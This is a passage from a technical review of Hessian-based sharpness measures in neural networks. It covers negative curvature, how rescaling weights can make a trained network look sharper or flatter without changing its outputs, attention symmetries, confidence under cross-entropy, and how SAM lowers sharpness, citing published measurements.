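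tr(H) = trace of the Gauss–Newton term ≥ 0.

The argument holds for convolutions, because a weight reused at many positions still enters all of the layer's sums linearly. It also holds with skip connections and max pooling.

Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, give a formula that confirms the result independently for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. For one example with input x, hidden activations f(yₖ), output weights vₖ, predicted probability p and label q, the contribution to the trace is

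p(1 − p)[1 + Σₖ f(yₖ)² + (1 + ‖x‖²) Σₖ (vₖ f′(yₖ))²] + (p − q)(1 + ‖x‖²) Σₖ vₖ f″(yₖ).

Everything multiplied by p(1 − p) is positive. The prediction error p − q appears only in terms that contain f″, the second derivative of the activation, which is zero for a ReLU.

This limits the cancellation argument. A plain ReLU network cannot have eigenvalues that sum to −2, as in one of the invented cases of the previous section. Its trace can be zero on a curved surface, but only if the whole Gauss–Newton term is zero, because a matrix with no negative eigenvalues has zero trace only when all its entries are zero. That happens at the origin of the two-weight example, where no small change to a single weight affects the output. Training also cannot lower the trace of such a network by making its negative eigenvalues more negative, because the residual term's positive eigenvalues grow to offset them.

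With one hidden layer, the residual term's eigenvalues come in pairs of exactly equal size and opposite sign, because the output is linear in each layer's weights when the other layer's weights are held fixed. Galli and colleagues found pairs like these in their stuck image networks.

The result fails for several common designs:

- Smooth activations. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, and its second derivative at zero is about 0.80. Take a network that outputs v·GELU(w), with v = 1, w = 0 and a target of 1. The Gauss–Newton term contributes 0.5 to the trace and the residual term −1.60, so the trace is −1.10. With a target of 0.1 the error is ten times smaller and the trace is 0.34.
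- Normalisation layers, which divide a layer's signals by their own spread. Suppose a network outputs x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) and the target is 0.9. At (1, 0) the output is 1, its highest possible value, so the Gauss–Newton term is zero. The eigenvalues are 0 and −0.2, and the trace is −0.2 even though the loss is only 0.01.
- Attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. Its weights pass through exponentials, so the output is not piecewise linear in them.
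- Weights that appear in more than one layer. Some language models use the same table of weights at the input and the output, and a product such as w·w has a second derivative of 2.

Even for a plain ReLU network, the result concerns curvature at a point, and a larger step can cross a kink. For the loss (max(0, w) − 1)² at w = −0.05, both the slope and the curvature are zero. Increasing w by 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9025, while decreasing it by 0.1 leaves the loss at 1, so the average change is about −0.049. The average change in loss over random steps of a fixed size can therefore be negative where the trace is not.

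By this derivation, the full trace and the Gauss–Newton trace are equal in a plain ReLU network, so cancellation could not explain why one works better than the other as a penalty. Dauphin and colleagues compared the two penalties in residual networks with normalisation layers, where the traces can differ. They estimated each trace from a single random draw, in which the off-diagonal residual entries add noise, though they report that using two draws made no difference.

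### Measurements in small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for small ReLU networks. Some networks classified 1,000 MNIST digits, and others, with 18 to 434 weights, separated two clouds of points. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were large and positive. Adding hidden units increased the number of eigenvalues near zero but barely changed the large ones. When training on the point clouds ended, the gradient norm was about 0.0001 and the Hessian still had small negative eigenvalues.

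The many eigenvalues near zero help to explain why negative ones remain. An eigenvalue is negative only if the residual term outweighs the Gauss–Newton term along its eigenvector, and the Gauss–Newton term is small in most directions. Kühn and Rosenow compared a ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, to a linear network and predicted that it would have just 900 directions of high curvature. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian covered 95 per cent of the space spanned by those 900 directions. Even a weak residual term could make the curvature negative in some of the remaining 400,000 or so directions.

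Negative curvature also extends over a shorter distance than positive curvature. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 3.3 million weights, on MNIST. They moved the weights along individual eigenvectors and compared the true loss with the quadratic approximation. Each move was α times the slope along that eigenvector, so α is like a learning rate, not a distance.

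The approximation stayed acceptable up to α = 1 along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, but failed once α exceeded about 0.05 in either direction along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. When Alain and colleagues fitted a parabola to the loss over a wider range, its curvature was consistently higher than the Hessian eigenvalue, especially in the negative directions. The two-weight loss also curves downwards near the starting point and upwards further out.

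The negative directions also changed quickly. The eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other times in training, whereas the curvature along a top eigenvector tracked the top eigenvalue. But the directions that offered the largest single drops in training loss had negative curvature, and the available drop did not shrink during training. These results come from one network, and Alain and colleagues deliberately left generalisation out of the study.

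Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested whether negative curvature fades with the training loss. They trained a network with 6,220 weights on 500 MNIST digits until it reached a minimum, then continued training at various learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1, using anywhere from 5 to 250 images per batch. Each combination produced a different amount of noise, which kept the training loss at a different level above its minimum. Plotted against each other, the training loss and the sum of the negative eigenvalues fell almost exactly on a straight line, with a fitted slope of −40.07 and an intercept of −0.000012.

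Wei and Schwab had predicted this from a model of a valley whose walls change in steepness along its length. If the weights sit at a distance θ from the valley floor, on a wall with curvature λ, the loss is ½λθ². Where the wall becomes less steep in both directions along the valley, moving either way lowers the loss. The resulting negative curvature is also proportional to θ², so its magnitude rises and falls with the loss.

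Their model treats the valley as straight. The valley x₁x₂ = 1 bends, so its negative eigenvalue shrinks with the square root of the loss rather than in proportion to it. In a network whose loss is averaged over 500 examples, errors of opposite sign may cancel much of this effect. The straight line is good evidence that the negative eigenvalues in this small network came from its distance to a minimum, but other networks need not follow the same law.

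### Measurements in language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured negative curvature in much larger networks. They trained GPT-style language models with 43 million to 787 million weights and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. Negative eigenvalues persisted throughout pretraining. After the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises from zero over the first 4 per cent of steps, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of λmax.

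Researchers usually save computation by estimating the lowest eigenvalue from one batch of data, which makes it look too negative. Suppose one batch has curvatures of −1 and 1 along two directions, and another has 1 and −1. Each batch has a lowest eigenvalue of −1, but the average Hessian is zero. Cai and colleagues found a milder version of this at a single checkpoint. Across ten batches, the top eigenvectors pointed in nearly the same direction, while the bottom eigenvectors were almost perpendicular and their eigenvalues varied widely.

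They therefore used a method that draws a new batch at every step. The method adds a trial amount c to every eigenvalue and repeatedly updates a vector with the shifted Hessian. On average, the vector keeps growing only if the full Hessian has an eigenvalue below −c, so searching over c finds the lowest eigenvalue. Each trial took 50 to 100 steps. Earlier figures from single batches probably overstate negative curvature, perhaps by a lot.

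The limit of a tenth applies to a modified Hessian of these language models, not the ordinary one. Adam, the optimiser that trained them, scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, and Cai and colleagues rescaled the Hessian to match. They also added the weight-decay coefficient, typically 0.1, to every eigenvalue. If the modified Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the ordinary Hessian must have one too, because this rescaling cannot change how many eigenvalues are negative and adding a positive number cannot create new ones. But the rescaling can change their size relative to λmax. Cai and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian only for two small image networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, where they report the same general pattern.

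The choice of text also affects these measurements. Adam's scaling greatly inflates the curvature of weights tied to rare words, which can then dominate λmax. Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary and removed sequences with rare tokens, keeping 94.3 per cent of their measurement data. Including those sequences would probably have raised λmax and made the negative eigenvalues smaller relative to it.

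This negative curvature is small, but it makes the quadratic approximation fail over many steps. Under the approximation, the weights would diverge along the negative directions at any learning rate, and a lower rate would only delay this. Actual training stayed stable, so the loss must start to curve upward along these directions before the weights move far, as in LeNet.

### How far each measure is off

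At the start of training, the trace and λmax are poor measures of flatness. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, reports that the eigenvalues of randomly initialised networks are spread symmetrically around zero. They therefore largely cancel in the trace, and λmax reflects only the positive half of the spectrum. The residual term is also large at this stage because the errors are large. As training proceeds, the negative side of the spectrum usually shrinks and a few large positive eigenvalues appear.

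Late in training, negative curvature has little effect on λmax. λmax does not include the negative eigenvalues, and the residual term can change it by no more than the residual term's own largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the two-weight network at a loss of 0.01, that is at most about 6 per cent of λmax. The slope may still matter more than either eigenvalue, as the previous section explained, but that problem does not depend on negative curvature.

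The effect of negative eigenvalues on the trace is harder to judge. In a plain ReLU network, the Hessian trace always equals the Gauss–Newton trace, but in a language model the two may differ. Even if the lowest eigenvalue is at most a tenth of λmax in magnitude, many small negative eigenvalues can add up. If λmax is 1, for example, a million eigenvalues of −0.0001 lower the trace by 100. Cai and colleagues measured the two ends of the spectrum but not the sum of the eigenvalues.

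Subtracting an estimate of the Gauss–Newton trace from an estimate of the full Hessian trace directly measures how much the residual term contributes. For cross-entropy, Dauphin and colleagues estimate the Gauss–Newton trace by drawing a label at random from the network's predictions and computing the squared length of the loss gradient for that label, which equals the trace on average.

A low training loss is also weaker evidence that the Gauss–Newton term dominates the Hessian for cross-entropy than for squared error. With squared error, the residual term shrinks with the errors while the Gauss–Newton term stays roughly the same size, but with cross-entropy both shrink. In the formula of Omae and colleagues, the Gauss–Newton term has the factor p(1 − p) and the residual term has the factor p − q. At p = 0.99 with a label of q = 1, these factors are 0.0099 and −0.01.

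If a classifier's score for the correct class is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and x₃ and x₄ are both zero, then increasing x₃ and x₄ together raises the score and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has negative curvature in that direction.

| Score | Loss | λmax | Lowest eigenvalue | Ratio of their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.060 | −0.0067 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00086 | −0.000045 | 0.05 |

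Doubling the score cuts the loss about 150-fold, but the size of the negative eigenvalue only falls from a ninth of λmax to a nineteenth. Networks trained with cross-entropy can therefore keep negative curvature that is noticeable relative to λmax long after they fit their data. In absolute terms the curvature nearly disappears, and λmax falls about 70-fold while the predicted probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

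### Negative curvature and accuracy on new data

Gabdullin makes the most direct attempt to connect negative eigenvalues with generalisation, using the ratio of the lowest eigenvalue to λmax. This ratio is close to −1 at initialisation and rises towards zero as negative curvature shrinks. Among checkpoints with nearly the same training accuracy, Gabdullin recommends the one with the highest ratio.

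The networks were trained on CINIC-10 without its CIFAR-10 images and then tested on CIFAR-10, so "generalisation" here means accuracy on a related dataset. For a 20-layer residual network, selecting a checkpoint by the ratio gave epoch 300, with 56.9 per cent accuracy, while selecting the lowest λmax gave epoch 1,000, with 55.4 per cent. For a vision transformer, an image network built on attention, selecting by the ratio gave 56.8 per cent accuracy and selecting by λmax gave 56.4 per cent.

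Two comparisons, one nearly a tie, are weak evidence, and there is a simpler explanation than negative curvature. Gabdullin found that all the eigenvalues shrink towards zero if training continues after accuracy has levelled off, much as in the cross-entropy example. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest λmax therefore favours late checkpoints whether or not they are better. Dividing one eigenvalue by another removes this shared shrinkage, which alone could explain the advantage.

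Gabdullin's other results count against a simple link between the sign of the eigenvalues and generalisation. A vision transformer from earlier work had mainly negative eigenvalues and still reached 82 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set for ImageNet. Four other networks all reached 99 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one trained with the AdaHessian optimiser had a mainly positive spectrum at epoch 86 and a mainly negative one at epoch 87. Its test accuracy was 49 per cent, between the 43 and 50 per cent of two networks with mainly positive spectra, one trained with plain SGD and the other with SGD and momentum. The fourth, trained with AdamW, reached 54 per cent.

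Gabdullin attributes the mainly negative spectra to optimisers that average or clip gradients, and advises against using the ratio in such cases. That explanation is doubtful, because an optimiser affects the Hessian only through the weights it reaches. Estimation error could partly explain such a sudden swing, because the lowest eigenvalue varies so much from batch to batch.

Stronger evidence that the residual term matters during training comes from Dauphin and colleagues, who trained networks with a penalty on the length of the gradient. Minimising this penalty requires the product of the Hessian and the gradient, which includes the residual term. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Strengthening the penalty harmed the ReLU networks but improved the GELU ones, up to a penalty weight of 0.1.

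To test whether second derivatives caused the difference, Dauphin and colleagues altered the derivatives that the software computed but not the activations themselves. When they gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, a narrow bump around zero, its accuracy under the penalty nearly matched GELU's. When they set GELU's second derivative to zero, it did as poorly as ReLU. SAM worked with both activations. They attribute this to its finite uphill step, because comparing gradients at two separate points detects the kinks that ReLU's second derivative misses. The experiment shows that part of the residual term can help training find better solutions, but not that the negative eigenvalues left at the end make a solution worse.

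The trace can also mislead when there is almost no negative curvature. Wei and Schwab tracked an 18-layer residual network and a VGG16 network as they trained on CIFAR-10. From each of several thousand points during training, they ran noise-free, full-batch gradient descent until the training loss fell to about 0.005. The trace at the resulting points fell on average over training, as their theory of SGD predicts, but it kept falling slightly after the validation loss had begun to rise. Their linear relation implies that negative eigenvalues should be tiny so close to the valley floor, so cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues is an unlikely cause of the mismatch.

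## How the scale of the weights changes sharpness without changing predictions

The trace and λmax depend on the size of a network's weights. In many networks, multiplying some weights and dividing others can leave every output the same but change the curvature. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, larger weights also make the predictions more confident, which flattens the loss even if every predicted class stays the same.

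### Rescaling a ReLU network

If the input to a ReLU is multiplied by a positive number α, so is its output. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by α therefore multiplies the layer's activations by α, and dividing the weights out of the layer by α cancels the change. With θ₁ for the weights into the layer and θ₂ for those out of it, the rescaling is

T_α: (θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α).

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling to show that the usual measures of sharpness cannot explain generalisation by themselves. The loss is the same before and after T_α, so the chain rule gives the new Hessian directly. Second derivatives between two weights in θ₁ are divided by α², those between two weights in θ₂ are multiplied by α², and mixed ones stay the same. If the diagonal entries for the two layers originally add up to A and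 B, the new trace is

A/α² + α²B.

At a minimum with a non-zero Hessian, at least one of A and B is positive, so we can make the trace as large as we like by choosing α. We can do the same with λmax, because it is at least as large as any diagonal entry of the Hessian. Given two networks, we can therefore always rescale the one that generalises better so that it is sharper than the other.

In the two-weight example, with loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², rescaling moves the weights along the valley x₁x₂ = 1. One Hessian eigenvalue is zero everywhere there, so the other equals the trace.

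| Weights | Output | Diagonal of the Hessian | Trace and λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5, 8 | 8.5 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0.02, 200 | 200.02 |

The trace rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last, but the three networks have the same loss on any training or test data.

This is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound from the first section. The bound holds at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but although the two networks generalise equally well, it is much looser at (10, 0.1), because the noise raises the loss more there and ‖w‖² is 100.01 instead of 2.

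Rescaling can make a minimum of this kind arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. The trace A/α² + α²B never falls below 2√(AB), which is 4 in the example, so (1, 1) is the flattest point in the valley. Weight normalisation, which replaces a group of weights w with s·v/‖v‖ and trains s and v instead, has no such limit. Multiplying v by α has no effect on the network but divides the curvature with respect to v by α². Dinh and colleagues point out that we can therefore make the non-zero curvature in v as small or as large as we like.

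The sharpness measure that Keskar and colleagues used in their large-batch experiments has the same weakness. If rescaling shrinks the first layer's length to the search radius or less, the search can set the whole layer to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input. A step of length 0.1 from (0.1, 10) can reach (0, 10), which raises the loss from 0 to 1, while the worst step of that length from (1, 1) raises it by only 0.0214. Keskar and colleagues also used a variant that searches only a random subspace of the weights. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with this variant, except in networks with weight normalisation.

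Rescaling the weights can also inflate a measure that ignores a few large eigenvalues. In a deeper network, we can shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarge that layer to keep the predictions the same. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, this can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

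Each neuron in the layer can also have its own α. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same symmetry neuron by neuron, so a layer with 1,000 hidden ReLUs has 1,000 scales that can vary independently. Part of the measured curvature therefore comes from how the weights represent the function, not from the function itself.

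### Whether the determinant avoids the problem

In the two-weight example, with y = x₁x₂ for the output, the determinant that Tahmasebi and colleagues chose for its invariance to rescaling is

4y² − (4y − 2)² = −4(3y − 1)(y − 1).

This depends only on the output, so it is invariant under rescaling. But it is zero wherever y = 1, which is the case at every minimum, so it cannot distinguish one minimum from another. The same happens in any network whose weights can be rescaled continuously without changing its output, because at a minimum the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the rescaling.

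In a footnote, Tahmasebi and colleagues define the "determinant" as the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. This avoids the zeros, but the product is no longer invariant when the weights are rescaled. Each minimum in the example has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the product equals the trace and rises from 4 at (1, 1) to 200.02 at (10, 0.1).

Even when the determinant is not zero, T_α leaves it unchanged only if the two layers have the same number of weights. T_α multiplies the determinant by α^(2(n₂ − n₁)), where θ₁ has n₁ weights and θ₂ has n₂. This factor is 1 in the example because each layer has one weight, but most networks have layers of different sizes. The accuracy of Det-SAM, reported earlier, is therefore not evidence that scale invariance is useful.

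### Whether trained networks reach such points

Dinh and colleagues construct their sharp minima by hand, so it is unclear whether training ever produces them. Granziol (2020) argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that practitioners do not rescale their networks during training, so the construction may have no effect in practice. Granziol adds that rescaling can also give a non-zero gradient almost any length, yet gradient descent still finds good solutions.

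The comparison with the gradient is not very convincing. A badly scaled gradient can slow training, but researchers don't usually use its length to predict which of two trained networks will do better on new data.

The two-weight example shows why the first reply is stronger. Under gradient descent with very small steps, x₁² and x₂² change at the same rate, −4(x₁x₂ − 1)x₁x₂, so x₁² − x₂² stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1). To end at (10, 0.1), a run must start with x₁² − x₂² = 99.99, which no sensible initialisation would produce.

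Smaller differences in sharpness are easier to reach. If training ends on the valley, the trace is 2√(c² + 4), where c is the starting value of x₁² − x₂². A run that starts at (3, 0.1) has c = 8.99 and ends with a trace of about 18.4, compared with 4 for a run that starts at (0.5, 0.5). Two runs can therefore learn the same function but differ more than fourfold in sharpness solely because they started from different weights.

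In networks with normalisation layers, training itself changes the scale. Batch normalisation divides each signal by its spread over a batch of examples, so multiplying all the weights just before it by α has no effect on the output. The loss is then constant along the direction of those weights, which makes the gradient g perpendicular to them. A gradient step with learning rate η gives

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²,

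so the weights grow at every step unless something shrinks them. For a given function, the curvature in these weights is proportional to 1/‖w‖². If the weights grow fivefold, that curvature falls 25-fold with no change in any prediction. A network can thus look flatter simply because it trained for longer or with less weight decay, the practice of shrinking the weights slightly at each step.

### Measuring perturbations relative to the weights

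Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence by measuring each perturbation δᵢ relative to the weight wᵢ that it changes. In its worst-case form, it is the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with Σᵢ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

The average form draws each δᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| and averages the change in loss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a short proof that rescaling leaves both forms unchanged. Suppose that multiplying each weight by a positive factor cᵢ never changes the network's function, whatever the weights are. T_α is an example. At the rescaled weights, write each perturbation as δᵢ = cᵢδ′ᵢ. Then:

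- δᵢ/(cᵢwᵢ) = δ′ᵢ/wᵢ, so the limit on δ′ is the same as the limit on perturbations at the original weights.
- The perturbed weights are cᵢ(wᵢ + δ′ᵢ), a rescaling of w + δ′, so the loss is L(w + δ′).

The two searches therefore cover the same losses and find the same maximum. The same substitution works for the average.

For small ρ, the average form is approximately ½ρ² times the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. At a minimum of the loss, the worst-case form is approximately ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |wᵢwⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. In the two-weight example, all four entries of this matrix equal 2 at every point along the valley with positive weights, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The adaptive versions of the trace and λmax are therefore both 4, and both forms of adaptive sharpness are about 0.02 for ρ = 0.1.

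Andriushchenko and colleagues check that the proof covers the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, including those that normalisation layers create. For layers separated by a GELU, the symmetry is only approximate. GELU(1) is 0.84, whereas GELU(10)/10 is almost 1, so multiplying the weights before the GELU by 10 and dividing those after it by 10 changes the function.

Adaptive sharpness can also mislead when weights are exactly zero, because it never perturbs them. At the origin of the two-weight example, it perturbs neither weight, so the adaptive sharpness is zero. The useless saddle there therefore looks flatter than every perfect solution, as it does under the ordinary trace.

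A more general approach uses the Fisher information matrix to measure the length of a step by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness defined this way stays the same under any smooth change of the weights that preserves the function. However, Dinh and colleagues had noted that rescaling makes a metric of this kind singular, so it assigns zero length to some steps, and any practical version has to deal with those directions.

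### Attention has more symmetries

Some changes to a transformer's weights preserve its outputs but are not rescalings of individual weights. An attention layer sets how strongly one word should draw on another by comparing a "query" computed from the first with a "key" computed from the second. The query matrix G and the key matrix K affect the resulting score only through the product GKᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing G by GM⁻¹ and K by KMᵀ leaves this product the same. Adaptive sharpness corrects for this only when M is diagonal, so that it scales the components separately.

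da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, count how much freedom this gives. In a single attention layer whose query, key, value and output matrices are all d by d, there are 4d² weights. The query–key pair and the value–output pair each allow any invertible d-by-d matrix, which accounts for d² redundant dimensions per pair. Half of the layer's weight space is therefore redundant. Low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a large model by adding products of two thin matrices, have the same kind of symmetry.

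A small example shows that adaptive sharpness can then fail as ordinary sharpness does. Let the query weights be g = (g₁, g₂), the key weights k = (k₁, k₂) and the loss (g₁k₁ + g₂k₂ − 1)². Each row of the table has zero loss, and suitable matrices M turn the first row into the other two.

| Query weights | Key weights | Score | Trace | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
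| (1.414, 0) | (0.707, 0) | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (11, −10) | 1 | 446 | 884 |

The second row is a rotation of the first. The rotation leaves the ordinary trace the same but doubles the adaptive trace. In the third row, two large key weights cancel in the score, and the adaptive trace is 442 times its value in the first row. We can raise the adaptive trace without limit by making the cancelling weights larger.

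Da Silva and colleagues propose treating all equivalent weights as a single point and measuring sharpness between these points. A first-order approximation of their measure recovers existing adaptive measures. They suspect that sharpness has predicted generalisation poorly in transformers because of the extra symmetries. The table shows that the symmetries could have this effect, but it does not show that trained transformers differ much in the redundant half of their weights.

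### Confidence under cross-entropy

A classifier can also become flatter without changing any of its decisions. Take a model with one weight w that predicts the correct class with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its cross-entropy loss is −ln p. Since the derivative of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), the slope of the loss is −(1 − p), and its curvature is

p(1 − p).

At w = 2, p is 0.881 and the curvature is 0.105. At w = 10, p is 0.99995 and the curvature is about 0.000045. The model predicts the same class in both cases, but the curvature is about 2,300 times smaller at w = 10.

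Unlike rescaling, this changes the predicted probabilities, so it matters whether generalisation means test error or the gap between test and training loss. Suppose the model classifies every training example correctly and gets 5 per cent of the test examples wrong, always with the same confidence. The loss is w higher on an error than on a correct answer, so the gap is 0.05w. As w rises from 2 to 10, the solution becomes flatter and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, while the test error stays at 5 per cent.

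Adaptive sharpness reduces the effect of weight scale but doesn't remove it. For one weight, it replaces the curvature with w²p(1 − p), which still falls 92-fold, from 0.42 at w = 2 to 0.0045 at w = 10.

Granziol extends the argument to deeper networks. When the training loss is low, cross-entropy behaves like an exponential of the network's outputs, so its Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by a shrinking exponential. For the loss exp(−w₁w₂w₃) with all three weights equal to s, the trace is 3s⁴exp(−s³). Doubling s from 1 to 2 multiplies s⁴ by 16 but divides the exponential by about 1,100, so the trace falls from 1.10 to 0.016. When s is below about 1.1, however, the polynomial grows faster than the exponential shrinks, so increasing the weights makes the loss sharper.

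### Solutions trained with and without L2 regularisation

L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. In the two-weight example with squared error, the trace is 2(x₁² + x₂²), so the penalty favours the flattest point on the valley. Under cross-entropy, however, Granziol predicted that the penalty would make the loss sharper, because it keeps the weights smaller and the predictions less confident. The penalty still usually improves accuracy on new data.

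Granziol tested this by training five kinds of network without the penalty and with a coefficient of 0.0005.

| Network and data | Validation accuracy, no L2 | Validation accuracy, L2 | λmax, no L2 | λmax, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48% | 94.08% | 12.26 | 15.84 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4% | 96.7% | 14.37 | 17.76 |
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 57.52 | 60.41 |
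| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 73.12% | 77.36% | 2.53 | 23.04 |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 80.6% | 1.69 | 40.00 |

In every case, the solution with L2 regularisation was sharper and more accurate. For the nine-layer network, Granziol also reports the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss), which was smaller for the sharper solution, at 1.57 compared with 1.89 without regularisation.

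Logistic regression is the cleanest test of the confidence effect because it has no hidden layer to rescale and its Hessian depends on the weights only through the predicted probabilities. The Hessian's mean eigenvalue rose from 0.0132 to 0.0171, so with 7,850 weights its trace rose from about 104 to about 134. But accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or 30 of the 5,000 validation images, so this case is better evidence about sharpness than about generalisation.

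λmax increased most in the two residual networks, by about 9-fold and 24-fold. Both use batch normalisation, so confidence may not be the whole explanation. L2 regularisation also keeps the weights before the normalisation layers small, which raises the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights without changing predictions. A fivefold difference in their size would be enough for a 24-fold difference in λmax.

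The measured sharpness also depends on whether batch normalisation is in training mode, where it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, or evaluation mode, where it uses fixed values saved from training. When Granziol measured the same two wide residual networks in evaluation mode, λmax was 0.027 without L2 and 21.2 with it. The ratio between the two values rose from 24 in training mode to almost 800, although neither network had changed.

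Granziol also compared optimisers. A VGG-16 network with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD, reached 73.5 per cent validation accuracy with a λmax of 10.1. With Gadam, which combines Adam with weight decay and averages the weights over the later part of training, it reached 75.8 per cent with a λmax of 387.8. Gadam's solution was more accurate on the validation data despite being about 38 times as sharp, and both solutions had a training accuracy above 99.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Gadam reached 95.1 per cent and SGD reached 94.3, and Gadam's λmax was about 18 times as large.

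These results show that ranking good networks by λmax can give the wrong order, but they do not isolate the cause, because the runs differed in weight decay, averaging and learning rate. Gadam's learning rate was 200 times smaller than SGD's, and a smaller learning rate can itself allow a larger λmax (see the next section).

### Normalising the outputs

One repair is to remove the scale of the network's outputs before measuring sharpness. The outputs of a classifier before they become probabilities are its logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues divide each logit by the standard deviation of the K logits for that example:

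z̃ₖ = zₖ / √((1/K) Σⱼ(zⱼ − z̄)²),

where z̄ is the mean logit. Multiplying the output layer by any positive number now has no effect, so a network cannot look flatter merely by becoming more confident. In the one-weight model, the logits can be written as w and 0. Their standard deviation is w/2, so the normalised logits are 2 and 0 for any positive w, and the points w = 2 and w = 10 become equivalent.

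Normalising the logits also limits how confident a network can be, especially when there are few classes. With ten classes, the best possible normalised logits are 3 for the correct class and −1/3 for the rest, which give the correct class a probability of 0.757 and a loss of 0.278. Even a network whose ordinary training loss is near zero therefore cannot have a normalised loss below 0.278.

The network may not be at a minimum of the normalised loss, because training never minimised that loss. Its worst-case sharpness at small radii may therefore reflect the slope of the loss more than the curvature. A later section covers tests on many trained networks of whether the repair improves predictions of generalisation in practice.

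### How SAM can lower sharpness through the logits

If confidence lowers sharpness, a training method designed to find flat solutions might simply produce confident ones. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* after finding that SAM made language models worse.

To first order in ρ, SAM adds a penalty of ρ‖g‖ to the loss, where g is the gradient. The gradient of this penalty is ρHu, where u is the unit vector along g. Splitting H into its Gauss–Newton and residual terms splits the penalty's effect in two. The Gauss–Newton part acts through the logits, and the residual part acts through how the network's outputs respond to its weights. Singh and colleagues call these the logit path and the functional path.

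The logit path contains the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. This matrix generalises p(1 − p) to many classes, and it shrinks to zero as the network puts all its probability on one class, even if that class is wrong. Over-confidence alone can therefore reduce this kind of sharpness.

Singh and colleagues measured the two paths during training. In vision transformers, the two were similar in size for most of the run. In language models, the logit path was far larger after the first few steps. The two also tended to point in opposing directions, so following the logit path could undo progress along the functional one. This shows that SAM acts mainly through the logit path in language models, but it does not directly prove that the models became over-confident.

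The final networks fit the explanation. The table shows four versions of a language model with 23.9 million weights, not counting its word embeddings. The AdamW model is the baseline, trained without SAM. Preconditioned SAM scales the uphill step the way Adam scales its updates. The last method also leaves out the logit path, by measuring the prediction errors at the original weights and using the perturbed weights only for the outputs' derivatives.

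| Training method | Evaluation loss | λmax | Trace | Gauss–Newton trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 | 4,745 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 | 3,231 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 | 3,098 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 | 2,504 |

SAM had by far the lowest λmax and the worst evaluation loss. The method with the lower λmax had the lower loss in only two of the six pairs of methods. The method with the lower trace had the lower loss in five, every pair except SAM and AdamW. The differences in loss look small, but Singh and colleagues report that the loss varies between repeated runs only in about the fourth decimal place.

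The table also helps answer the previous section's question about how much negative curvature distorts the trace in language models. In all four cases, the full trace is 3 to 7 per cent larger than the Gauss–Newton trace, so the residual term adds slightly to the trace. Cancellation therefore cannot explain why SAM looks flatter than AdamW.

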